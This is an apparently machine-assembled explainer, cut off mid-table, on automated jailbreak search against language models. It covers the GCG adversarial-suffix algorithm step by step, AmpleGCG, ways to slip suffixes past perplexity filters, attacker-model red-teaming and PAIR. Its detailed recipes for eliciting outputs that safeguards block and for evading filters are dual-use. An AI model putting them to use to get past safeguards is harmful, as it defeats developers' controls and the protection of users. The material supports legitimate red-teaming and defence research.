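# Automated adversarial prompt search and the transfer of attacks between language models

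## What is an automated attack on a frozen language model?

An automated attack on a language model is a computer program that searches for prompts that make the model produce output its developer meant to prevent. Developers run such programs on their own models to find and repair weaknesses. Other people can run them against models already in public use. These models are usually frozen, meaning that their weights, the very large set of numbers that training produced, stay fixed while people use them. This helps attackers, because a prompt that breaks a frozen model today will still break it next month unless something other than the weights changes. Two main questions are how much time automated search saves an attacker and whether a prompt found on one model also works on others.

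### Tokens, refusals and filters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, define the model as a mapping from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. Software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete reply y, made of tokens y₁ to yₖ, to an input x is therefore a product of single steps:

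p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

After the words "A clear sky at noon is", the model assigns most of the probability to "blue" and a few alternatives, but every other token in the vocabulary gets a little. Replies the developer does not want also have some probability, normally a tiny one, and an attack is an attempt to find an input x that makes that probability large.

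The user controls only part of x, because a chat program adds a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and markers that separate the speakers. Even so, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens, so a search program can test only a tiny fraction of them and has to choose carefully which ones to try.

A model trained on internet text can write many things that no company wants to publish, so developers train it further. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on a model built to attack other models, describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from written demonstrations of proper behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it receives malicious prompts and earns rewards for safe replies. Both methods make unwanted replies less likely and refusals more likely. Neither reliably removes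 the ability to produce unwanted replies, which is why NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attackers as trying to "recover or re-enable" it.

Some providers add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens the language model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, studied two in commercial use: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5. To succeed against a guarded model, an attacker's prompt must both get past the classifier and draw a useful answer from the model behind it.

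A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to give help that its training or filters should have withheld. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions from a source that has no authority to give them. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about biscuits, and the page might contain an instruction to recommend one brand above all others. If the assistant obeys, the injection has worked, even though nothing in the reply is harmful in itself. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Its taxonomy also includes a direct form, in which the user's own message overrides the developer's instructions, so jailbreaks and prompt injections partly overlap. The same search methods work for both.

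### The failure surface

Take a harmless case. A developer has told an assistant never to write the word "blue", and a tester wants to know which inputs make it do so anyway. The set of all such inputs is the failure surface:

F = { x : J(x, S(x)) > τ }

Here S(x) is the system's reply to input x, J is the judge (a rule, classifier, model or person) that scores the reply, and τ is the score above which the reply counts as a failure. For the forbidden word, J can be a simple text check that gives 1 if "blue" appears and 0 otherwise. No such check exists for harmful advice, and judges make mistakes that can distort every figure based on their scores. F also depends on τ, because the same system has fewer failures when the threshold is higher.

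The definition assumes that one input always gets the same reply. Most chat systems draw their tokens at random, so the same prompt may succeed on one try but not on the next. Each input x therefore has a failure probability, q(x), the chance that a freshly drawn reply scores above τ. For example, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, drew 100 continuations of one fixed input from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found an explicitly racist statement in 63 of them.

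Sampling helps the attacker, who can submit the same prompt repeatedly. If the draws are independent and each fails with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A prompt that fails one time in a hundred looks safe in a quick test, but has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 tries. A tester claiming that an input lies outside the failure surface therefore has to specify a number of tries as well as a threshold.

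### Frozen weights, changing system

S(x) stands for the whole system, which includes the weights, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the safeguard classifier and the rules for suspending accounts. The other parts can change while the weights stay the same. A new filter can therefore remove a prompt from the product's failure surface even though the prompt remains in the bare model's failure surface.

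For this reason, researchers who test guarded systems carefully give two dates, one for the model and one for its safeguards. Davies and colleagues tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 29 September 2025, behind classifiers as they were on 27 November 2025. Someone who repeated the test later on the same weights might be testing a different system, because the classifiers could have changed.

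### What the attacker can see

The speed of a search depends heavily on the feedback it gets after each failed attempt. The table uses the example of the assistant with the forbidden word, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Access | What the attacker learns from a failed try | What a search can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | An estimate, for each token of the prompt, of how every possible replacement would change the probability of "blue" | Pick promising replacements before testing any |
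| Token probabilities | The probability of "blue" rose from 0.1% to 0.3% | Keep improvements too small to alter the visible reply |
| Text replies | A polite refusal that mentions the rule | Use the wording of the refusal to revise the prompt |
| One bit | Blocked | Separate success from failure, and nothing more |

Researchers call the first row white-box access. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data, but the weights are enough for a search over prompts, since anyone who has them can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the replies. Access to token probabilities falls between the two, as some services return them and others do not.

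With images, gradients make the search almost free. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed how a classifier's error would respond to each pixel and then shifted every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that made the error grow:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

In this formula, J is the training loss (not a judge), θ is the weights and y is the correct label. On images of handwritten digits, that single step produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple classifier and 89.4% in a stronger network. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so for text the program can use the gradient only to choose candidates, which it still has to test.

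A search can succeed even at the bottom of the table, where only the final label is available and nothing indicates which direction to move. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed this for image classifiers. Its program starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it step by step towards a normal photograph, keeping each step only if the classifier is still wrong. On VGG-19, a standard image network, the median squared distortion was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, compared with between 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for three methods with full access to gradients. Davies and colleagues have since shown that one flagged-or-not bit per query can also be enough for a search against deployed safeguard classifiers.

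Withholding information from an attacker slows the search but does not remove the inputs that make the model fail. It is easy to mistake a slower search for a more robust model. Brendel and colleagues complained that many defences of their day worked by masking gradients or adding noise, and that researchers had declared networks robust when the attacks were too weak. An attacker who lacks gradients can also develop the attack on a source model, whose weights he holds, and then try it on the target model, the one he wants to break.

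### One loop for every method

Nearly all the methods use the same loop. The program proposes a prompt, sends it to the model, scores the reply, keeps or discards the prompt, and starts again from the prompts it has kept.

A run against the assistant that must not say "blue" might start with the program asking for the colour of a clear sky. The assistant refuses, which scores 0. The program then asks it to spell the colour letter by letter, and it complies, with hyphens between the letters. A person would say this breaks the rule, but the text check finds no "blue" and scores the reply 0, so the program discards its most promising idea. With a judge that gave partial marks, the program would have kept it. Later the program asks for the title of Gershwin's rhapsody for piano and jazz band, and the assistant's answer contains the forbidden word.

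The main families of attack differ mostly in how they propose new prompts. Gradient-guided methods use the model's gradients to choose new tokens for an adversarial suffix, a string (often meaningless to people) that the attacker appends to a request. Other methods use an attacker model, a second language model that drafts prompts and revises them based on the replies. Evolutionary methods maintain a population of prompts, change them at random and keep the best.

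Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether an attacker succeeds more often, for the same number of queries, when it can see the results of its earlier attempts. The attacker, which was the same language model throughout, tried to make a GPT-5-series model ignore its system or developer instructions. It made either independent attempts or sequential ones with the earlier results in view. Success rose with the number of queries in both cases, but it rose further with sequential attempts, and the gap was widest at high query counts. The result comes from one attacker on one set of tasks. The attacker's tool could also return token probabilities and comments from judge models, which is more than an outsider usually gets, so the advantage may be smaller in real attacks.

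### Counting successes

The query budget is the number of times an attacker may call the target model. Some authors define the attack success rate as the share of attempts that work. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI define it as the share of test cases in which at least one attack works within the budget. A prompt that works one time in a hundred has a success rate of 1% by the first definition and, with 300 tries allowed, about 95% by the second. Both figures are correct, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

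A budget that counts only queries to the target can also leave out work done on a source model. An attacker who spends a week on the source model may need only one query to the target.

Attacks also differ in how widely they work. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, on a given model. An attack transfers when it works on a request or model it wasn't optimised for, including a newer version of the same model. A suffix that works for every request on one model may still fail on another, and a prompt that works on five models may do so for only one question.

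### From image classifiers to text

The problem is older than language models. NIST traces it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Modern research on it begins with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network give it a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried, usually one too small to see, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

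Szegedy and his co-authors covered images of digits with random noise until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes found by optimisation were roughly a sixteenth as large and reduced accuracy to zero. They described such failures as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an example is unlikely to find. A system can therefore pass a test that uses random inputs even if a search would break it in minutes.

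The same paper reported the first surprising result about transfer, which was that images made to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different data. In its main comparison of digit classifiers, the share of images that also fooled a second network ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single patterns of faint noise that changed a network's label for most photographs. A pattern computed on VGG-19 changed the label of 77.8% of images on that network and of 54% to 74% on five others. A pattern computed on GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of labels on GoogLeNet itself but only 39% to 46% on the other networks. Transfer therefore depended on the source network as well as the target, and a high success rate on the source network did not predict it.

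In 2019 Wallace and colleagues applied the idea to text. Their universal adversarial triggers are short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text follows. The search starts from a dummy phrase, uses gradients to propose replacement tokens, and keeps those that work best over a batch of inputs. On a task where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the cases where it does follow. A third model, which the search did not use, lost slightly more accuracy than the two models that supplied the gradients.

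The results for question answering were less clear-cut. The "attack success rate" was the share of questions on which the model gave exactly the planted answer. For one trigger aimed at "who" questions, the rate was 48.3% on the source model, 21.9% on a model of different design and 4.2% on a third. Searching on two source models at once made the trigger less effective on the original source model but more effective on all the others. The GPT-2 trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 three times the size, which produced explicit racism in 58% of samples.

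GPT-2 had no refusal training, so these triggers were not jailbreaks. Automatic search at first did poorly against chat models with refusal training, and handwritten jailbreaks worked better. Zou and colleagues attributed the difficulty to tokens being discrete, and in 2023 they published GCG, a gradient-guided method that largely overcame it.

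## How does gradient-guided search find an adversarial suffix?

With white-box access, a program can start from an arbitrary suffix and improve it one token at a time. The best-known method is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), by Zou and colleagues, and most later gradient methods modify it.

### Why tokens make the search hard

Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even testing every single-token change to one suffix would take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 runs of the model.

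A language model converts each input token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary continuously, and everything after that is smooth arithmetic. Zou and colleagues found it fairly easy to attack a model by adjusting the embeddings directly. But the adjusted numbers usually don't match any token in the vocabulary, and a public chat service accepts only text. Two earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA, optimised continuous quantities and then converted the result back into tokens. When Zou and colleagues ran both on Llama 2, with a separate search for each of 100 harmful requests, neither method got the model to comply with any of them.

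### Gradients as a shortlist

The method that worked keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to rank possible swaps. It goes back to Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who attacked text classifiers. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, set to 1 for the character in use and 0 for all the others. A program can compute the slope of the loss L with respect to every entry, including the zeros. The estimated effect of replacing symbol a at position i with symbol b is then

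ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂eᵢ,b − ∂L/∂eᵢ,a

where eᵢ,b is the entry for symbol b at position i. One forward pass (running the text through the model to get the loss) and one backward pass (computing the slopes) give this estimate for every position and every replacement at once.

One of their examples was a news item about the 100th birthday of Soweto township. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the classifier from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", with 95%. Swapping whole words was harder, because the sentence had to keep its meaning for the new label to count as an error. Under that restriction, they fooled a film-review classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. Jailbreaks don't need the restriction, because no string of junk should get a chat model to give harmful help. Zou and colleagues suspect that researchers kept the restriction for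 too long, and that this partly explains why reliable attacks on chat models came so late.

The estimate can be wrong because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large one. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by using the gradient to pick the k most promising tokens for one position, running the model on all k, and keeping whichever did best. The aim was to find out what language models know, rather than to attack them. For judging film reviews, the search settled on the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed between the review and a blank for the model to fill. The model RoBERTa judged 91.4% of reviews correctly with that prompt and 85.2% with a sensible phrase the researchers had written by hand, so text that means nothing to a person can evidently steer a model better than plain English.

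### The GCG algorithm

GCG combines this kind of search with a loss suited to chat models. Let x be the request, s the suffix and t the beginning of the reply the attacker wants. The loss is

L(s) = −log p(t | x ⊕ s)

where ⊕ joins two pieces of text. The loss is 0 when the model is certain to begin with t, and it grows as t becomes less likely.

The target t is an affirmative opening that repeats the request. For "Write a poem about the sea", it would be something like "Sure, here is a poem about the sea". Zou and colleagues didn't use a complete answer as the target because many different answers would satisfy the attacker, and a target tied to one answer can't produce a suffix that works for other requests. They also decided against using just the first word, because a suffix telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would make "Sure" more likely without getting the question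 answered. The method therefore relies on chat models usually continuing a response the way they began it.

Each round of the search has five steps. The numbers are the settings from the original experiments, with a suffix of 20 tokens.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps out of 640,000.
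3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random and make 512 new suffixes, each with one token changed.
4. Run the model on every new suffix and compute its exact loss.
5. Adopt the suffix with the lowest loss and go back to step 1, for 500 rounds.

AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG draws its candidates from all 20 positions. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change, but it made a large difference to their results.

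For a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses over several requests xⱼ, each with its own target tⱼ, and if desired over several models m:

L(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ −log pₘ(tⱼ | xⱼ ⊕ s)

The search also sums the gradients, after scaling each to the same length so that no single request dominates. Summing is simplest if the models share a vocabulary, because their gradients then have matching entries. The search begins with one request and adds another only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for every request from the start.

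### One step by hand

A toy version of the assistant that must not say "blue" shows why the program needs both the gradient and the exact test. Its vocabulary has six words, and each gives a hint of a certain strength: "tax" −1, "the" 0, "cup" 1, "sea" 2, "sky" 4 and "sapphire" 8. The suffix has two words, and the second counts double, so the total hint is h = v₁ + 2v₂. The assistant is most likely to say "blue" when h is 5. Weaker hints leave it talking about something else, and stronger ones set off a refusal. Its loss is

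L = −log p("blue") = (5 − h)² / 6

The search starts from "tax the", where h = −1 and L = 6, so the probability of "blue" is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. The slope of the loss with respect to h is −2(5 − h)/6 = −2. The gradient entry for a word of strength v is therefore −2v in the first position and −4v in the second. With a shortlist of two words per position, the program picks "sapphire" and "sky" for both. Suppose it then draws three of these four swaps at random.

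| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Exact new loss | Probability of "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second word to "sapphire" | −32 | 16.67 | Practically 0 |
| Second word to "sky" | −16 | 0.67 | 51% |
| First word to "sky" | −10 | 0.17 | 85% |

The gradient ranks the three swaps in the reverse of their true order. The predicted drop for its top-ranked swap is 32, which is impossible because the loss starts at 6 and can't go below 0, and the swap actually raises the loss a lot. Even so, the shortlist contains the best of the ten possible swaps. The exact test identifies it, and the program adopts "sky the".

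The search gets stuck at "sky the" because no single swap lowers the loss any further. The suffix "cup sea" would make h exactly 5 and "blue" certain, but reaching it means changing both words, and changing either one first raises the loss. Real searches get stuck in the same way, and much of the later work on GCG tries to avoid this.

### What a run costs

A full run needs 500 gradient computations and 256,000 exact evaluations. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) count 513,000 model evaluations for a search on two models, which matches this total for each model. They estimate that the search takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. A universal suffix for 25 requests on one model could take up to 6.4 million evaluations, though the real number is lower because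 the search adds the requests one at a time.

Published search times vary a good deal. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reports 122 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, to find separate suffixes for 100 requests on Llama 2, or a little over an hour each. Optimising one universal suffix took 6 hours. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) gives an average of 12 GPU hours per string, in experiments that included models fine-tuned to resist attacks.

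An attacker who just wants harmful answers from an open model hardly needs this search because, as Jain and colleagues point out, anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. The suffix is more useful to a tester who wants to measure the model as released, or to someone who hopes it will also work on a model whose weights are secret. Zou and colleagues also tried their suffixes on closed models, and the discussion of transfer covers those results.

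### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. In one test the model had to produce a given string exactly, and in another it had to make a reasonable attempt at a request. They used two open models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Vicuna is a chat model trained on ChatGPT's replies. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column is for a single suffix optimised on 25 requests and tried on 100 others.

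| Method | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama 2 | Separate suffix per request, Llama 2 | One suffix, new requests, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 56 | 84 |

AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of harmful requests to Vicuna, and GCG on 99%. GCG's advantage, which comes from considering token swaps at every position, was larger when the attack had to elicit an exact string or when the model was the better-defended Llama 2.

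The universal suffix succeeded on 84% of requests it had never seen, while separate searches succeeded on only 56% of the requests they were optimising for. A possible reason is that a search on one request can lower the loss in ways specific to that request's target phrase, while a suffix that has to work on 25 requests must act on what they have in common, which is the model's tendency to refuse.

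These figures date from 2023 and vary with who measures them. Liao and Sun reran GCG at its default settings, with a separate suffix for each of 30 requests, and got a 20% success rate on Llama 2. They counted an attack as successful only if a keyword check and a judge model both classified the reply as harmful.

### What later work changed

Liao and Sun also looked into why some suffixes with a low loss fail. The loss adds up over all the tokens of the target, so it can be low even when the first token is unlikely. Suppose the target has ten tokens. One suffix gives the first token a probability of 5% and the other nine 99% each, for a total loss of 3.1. Another gives every token 70%, for a loss of 3.6. GCG selects the first suffix because its loss is lower, but the model will probably open with a refusal and then go on refusing. The second suffix is more likely to start the reply as intended.

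GCG keeps only the candidate suffix with the lowest loss. Because low loss doesn't reliably identify a suffix that works, Liao and Sun kept all the candidates and tried each one. On Llama 2, success rose from 20% to 77% of requests, with an average of more than 12,000 different working suffixes per request. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the default method gets one attempt per request and this one gets a vast number. The count of working suffixes is more telling, because blocking the one suffix a search returns leaves thousands of others.

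Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, made three changes. They used a longer target that described the desired kind of answer in more detail, allowed several tokens to change in one round, and started each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. They tested each change separately on Llama 2, with 50 requests from AdvBench.

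| Version | Success rate | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | 54% | 510 |
| Longer target only | 82% | 955 |
| Several swaps per round only | 72% | 418 |
| Better starting suffix only | 68% | 64 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

The longer target improved success the most but nearly doubled the work, and the better starting point more than offset that increase. Someone still has to find the first suffix from scratch, but only once. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) helps explain why a borrowed suffix is such a good starting point. It covers 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2, a small Google model, each optimised for a single request. Most also worked on other requests, although a suffix had to work on only 2% of the instructions tested to count, and their strength varied widely.

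Other variants address the trap in the toy example. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) introduces MAGIC, which also changes several tokens at a time. It reached a 74% success rate, compared with 54% for plain GCG, in two-thirds of the time. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) let the search occasionally accept a slightly worse suffix. On a small Llama model, this raised success from 69% to 74% when measured by a crude check for refusal phrases, but brought no clear gain when GPT-4o judged the replies. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace one long search with many short ones and continue only the promising ones. They also change the universal loss, because a suffix can lower an average over requests by doing even better on the easy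 ones. They report higher success in less time for several GCG variants. People designed all of these variants, but a later project, Claudini, used an AI agent to design new ones.

Another shortcut is to train a model to write the suffixes. Liao and Sun collected working suffixes for 318 requests and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to write a suffix for a given request. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which presents a successor, reports that the training data contained 200 suffixes per request. The resulting model, AmpleGCG, wrote 200 suffixes for a new request in about 4 seconds, and at least one of them worked on Llama 2 for 99 of 100 test requests. Separate GCG searches had failed on 56 of those 100 requests, even when every candidate suffix was kept.

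AmpleGCG saves time, but only after a lot of computation to collect its training data. Liao and Sun ran GCG on 445 requests for this, which at their rate of 122 hours per 100 requests would take more than 500 GPU hours for Llama 2 alone. The success rate also depends on having 200 tries. Jia and colleagues list AmpleGCG at only 28% on Llama 2, and the most likely explanation for the gap is that the number of tries and the judges differed.

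### Larger models and models that reason

Most of these experiments used models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Tan and colleagues tried GCG on three newer open models and had GPT-4o judge the replies to AdvBench requests. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of requests to a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% of those to a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0% of those to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with twenty billion that reasons in writing before it answers. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B was higher, at 12.3%, on requests for harmful code.

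They conclude that larger models resist GCG better. Their experiment can't really establish this, because the three models come from three developers with different safety training, and only one is a reasoning model. The search was also short, with 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds. That makes 20,000 evaluations, about a thirteenth as many as in the original GCG search. An attack this weak would have a low success rate against a strong model whether or not the model's size made it strong. GCG's loss may also suit reasoning models badly, since they can reason at length before answering and may reconsider the request as they do.

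*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, though of transferred attacks. It optimised injections on Qwen3-4B, where 61.3% succeeded, and then tested them without further search on larger models of the same family. On the 235-billion-parameter model 24.4% succeeded, and on its reasoning variant 21.7%. Universal suffixes succeeded 29.6% and 22.3% of the time, respectively. Reasoning seems to have helped the model resist a little, but the experiment used only 20 pairs of tasks, and a suffix optimised directly on the large model might succeed far more often.

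Safety training can also make the search harder. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* reports that GCG still found suffixes for models that had gone through fine-tuning and adversarial training (training on attacks), but it needed longer suffixes, more rounds and sometimes a hand-picked starting string.

### Can a filter catch the gibberish?

GCG suffixes look like nothing a person would type, which suggests an easy defence. Jain and colleagues tested it with a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and its logarithm is the average of −log p over the tokens:

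log PPL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If a model assigns each token of a readable request a probability of one in ten, the request's log perplexity is 2.3. A random string whose tokens each have a probability of one in ten thousand has a log perplexity of 9.2. A prompt with 20 tokens of each kind has a log perplexity of 5.8, so a filter with a threshold of 4 would block it.

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that only text added by the attack would trigger the filter. They also tried a windowed version, which checks the text ten tokens at a time and blocks the prompt if the perplexity of any window is too high. Across five open models, at most 1% of GCG prompts got past the basic filter, and none got past the windowed one.

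An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss and search for a suffix that is both effective and fluent. GCG did poorly at finding such suffixes. When perplexity made up a tenth of the loss, nearly all the suffixes passed the basic filter and about 20% passed the windowed one, but they worked no better than the requests alone. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52% and the share passing the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues took GCG's poor results as a sign that defence may be easier for text than for images, but added that better optimisers could change this.

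The filter's main drawback is that it blocks harmless prompts from ordinary users. On a standard set of harmless instructions, the basic version blocked 6% of prompts on average and the windowed version 9%, with 16% for one of the models. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to refuse outright and suggested using the filter to flag prompts for closer inspection.

Liao and Sun showed that an attacker can also get gibberish past the basic filter by diluting it with readable text. In the example above, 100 readable tokens around the same 20 random ones lower the average to 3.5, below the threshold. With extra readable text and 100 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG succeeded on 80% of requests despite a perplexity filter, while plain GCG fell to 0%. A windowed filter should do better, because a stretch of gibberish scores just as high in a long prompt as in a short one.

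Checking perplexity in windows doesn't help against text that is fluent throughout. In the same test, AutoDAN, an evolutionary method that starts from a handwritten prompt and keeps it readable, succeeded on 42%. Readable attacks seem to be weaker, at least on better-defended models. Jia and colleagues list AutoDAN's success rate without any filter as 100% on Vicuna but only 26% on Llama 2, where plain GCG reached 54%. AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write readable suffixes, reached 24% on Llama 2. A perplexity filter therefore removes GCG's advantage on a model like Llama 2, but an attacker can still use prompts that read like ordinary English.

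## How can one language model find prompts that break another?

A language model can write thousands of prompts in ordinary English, which are much harder to filter than GCG's gibberish. It also needs only the target's replies, not its gradients. Early projects instructed an existing model to write such prompts, and later ones trained models to write them.

### Half a million test questions

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot based on the same model. A smaller model, the judge, estimated the probability r that a reply was offensive.

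At first, the attacking model continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 different questions this way, and the judge rated the replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) as offensive. A person could usually find a suitable opening for such a list in a few minutes.

Perez and colleagues then tried to raise the rate. They put five of the earlier questions into the list as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to exp(10r), so a question with r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.1. This drew offensive replies more often, and the questions stayed about as varied. Fine-tuning the attacker on the questions that had worked gave a similar success rate but less variety. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for each offensive reply, raised the rate above 40%.

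The failures were specific enough for developers to act on. One offensive joke that the chatbot told appeared 546 times in its training data and could be deleted from it. The chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words of its training text in 1,709 replies. When the attacker asked for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one. Some were real numbers of hospitals or private people that the chatbot gave as its own. The attacker also found things that paid human testers had missed, since 37 of the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive reply did not appear in an earlier collection of human-led attacks.

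Most of the questions were innocent, and the chatbot had little protection. Perez and colleagues did not claim to find every failure, and they pointed out that the attacking model's biases limit the questions it generates.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

The version of the attacker with the highest success rate asked repetitive questions. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often led to an offensive answer.

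Reinforcement learning trains the attacker to maximise its average reward, Σ p(x)R(x), where p(x) is the probability that it writes question x and R(x) is the reward that question earns. This average is highest when the attacker asks only the single best question, and adding a second question that works almost as well does not raise it.

Perez and colleagues countered this with a penalty for moving away from the original model p₀. In simplified form, the attacker maximises

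(1 − α) Σ p(x)R(x) − α KL(p ‖ p₀)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp( R(x)(1 − α)/α )

If the original model is equally likely to write two questions that earn rewards of 2 and 1, an attacker trained with α = 0.4 writes the higher-reward question 4.5 times as often as the other. With α = 0.3, the ratio is 10, and as α approaches 0, the probability of the lower-reward question also approaches 0. The "invisible" attacker was trained with α = 0.3. The attacker trained with α = 0.4 wrote questions about as varied and effective as those of the human testers.

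The penalty preserves whatever variety the original model had, but doesn't encourage the attacker to try anything new. A diversity reward does. In a simple version, the attacker earns

R(x) − λ · s(x)

where s(x) is the similarity between x and the closest earlier attack, and λ sets how much repetition costs. With λ = 1, an attack that always works but has a similarity of 0.9 to an old one earns 0.1. An attack that works half the time and has a similarity of 0.2 earns 0.3, so exploring pays better than repeating.

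Similarity between attacks is hard to measure because two prompts can use the same trick with few words in common, such as requests for a forbidden word in a limerick and in a sonnet. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft paper *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that their attackers settled on a few ways of framing a request. They tried two techniques that keep the choice of individual tokens more random. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. They conclude that the reward should compare strategies rather than tokens, though they did not test such a reward. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-RT*, also work at the level of strategies, and their program abandons redundant ones early. They report success rates up to 16.63% higher than existing methods.

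### PAIR and TAP

Perez and colleagues' attacker wrote most of its questions without seeing how the chatbot had answered the previous ones. In *PAIR*, the method Chao, Robey and colleagues describe in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), the attacker sees each answer before trying again. PAIR uses three models: an attacker that writes a prompt, a target that answers it, and a judge that decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the judge's score, comments on what went wrong, and writes a new prompt. No model's weights change, so the attacker learns only from its growing conversation.

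As a harmless example of this loop, suppose an assistant for a word game must never say "lantern". The attacker tries to make it say the word, and the judge is a text check for "lantern".

The attacker's first question is what people carried for light before electric torches. The assistant's answer mentions candles and oil lamps, which scores 0. The attacker's comment is that the assistant will discuss the subject and avoids only the word "lantern", so any question about the object will produce synonyms, and the next question needs an answer with a fixed name. The second question is which superhero wears a green power ring. The answer, "Hal Jordan", is correct but also scores 0. The attacker's next comment is that a character can have two names, and its third question is which festival closes the Chinese New Year. The assistant's answer is the Lantern Festival, and the search ends after three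 queries.

A person who read the three questions together might become suspicious. The assistant can't read them together because each one starts a new conversation, but the attacker has a record of all three.

PAIR runs many such conversations in parallel. The standard setting was 30 conversations of up to three attempts each, or at most 90 queries per request. Chao and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker and tried 100 harmful requests on seven targets. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, includes the queries from failed searches, assuming that each one used all 90.

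| Target | Requests on which PAIR succeeded | Queries in a successful search | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
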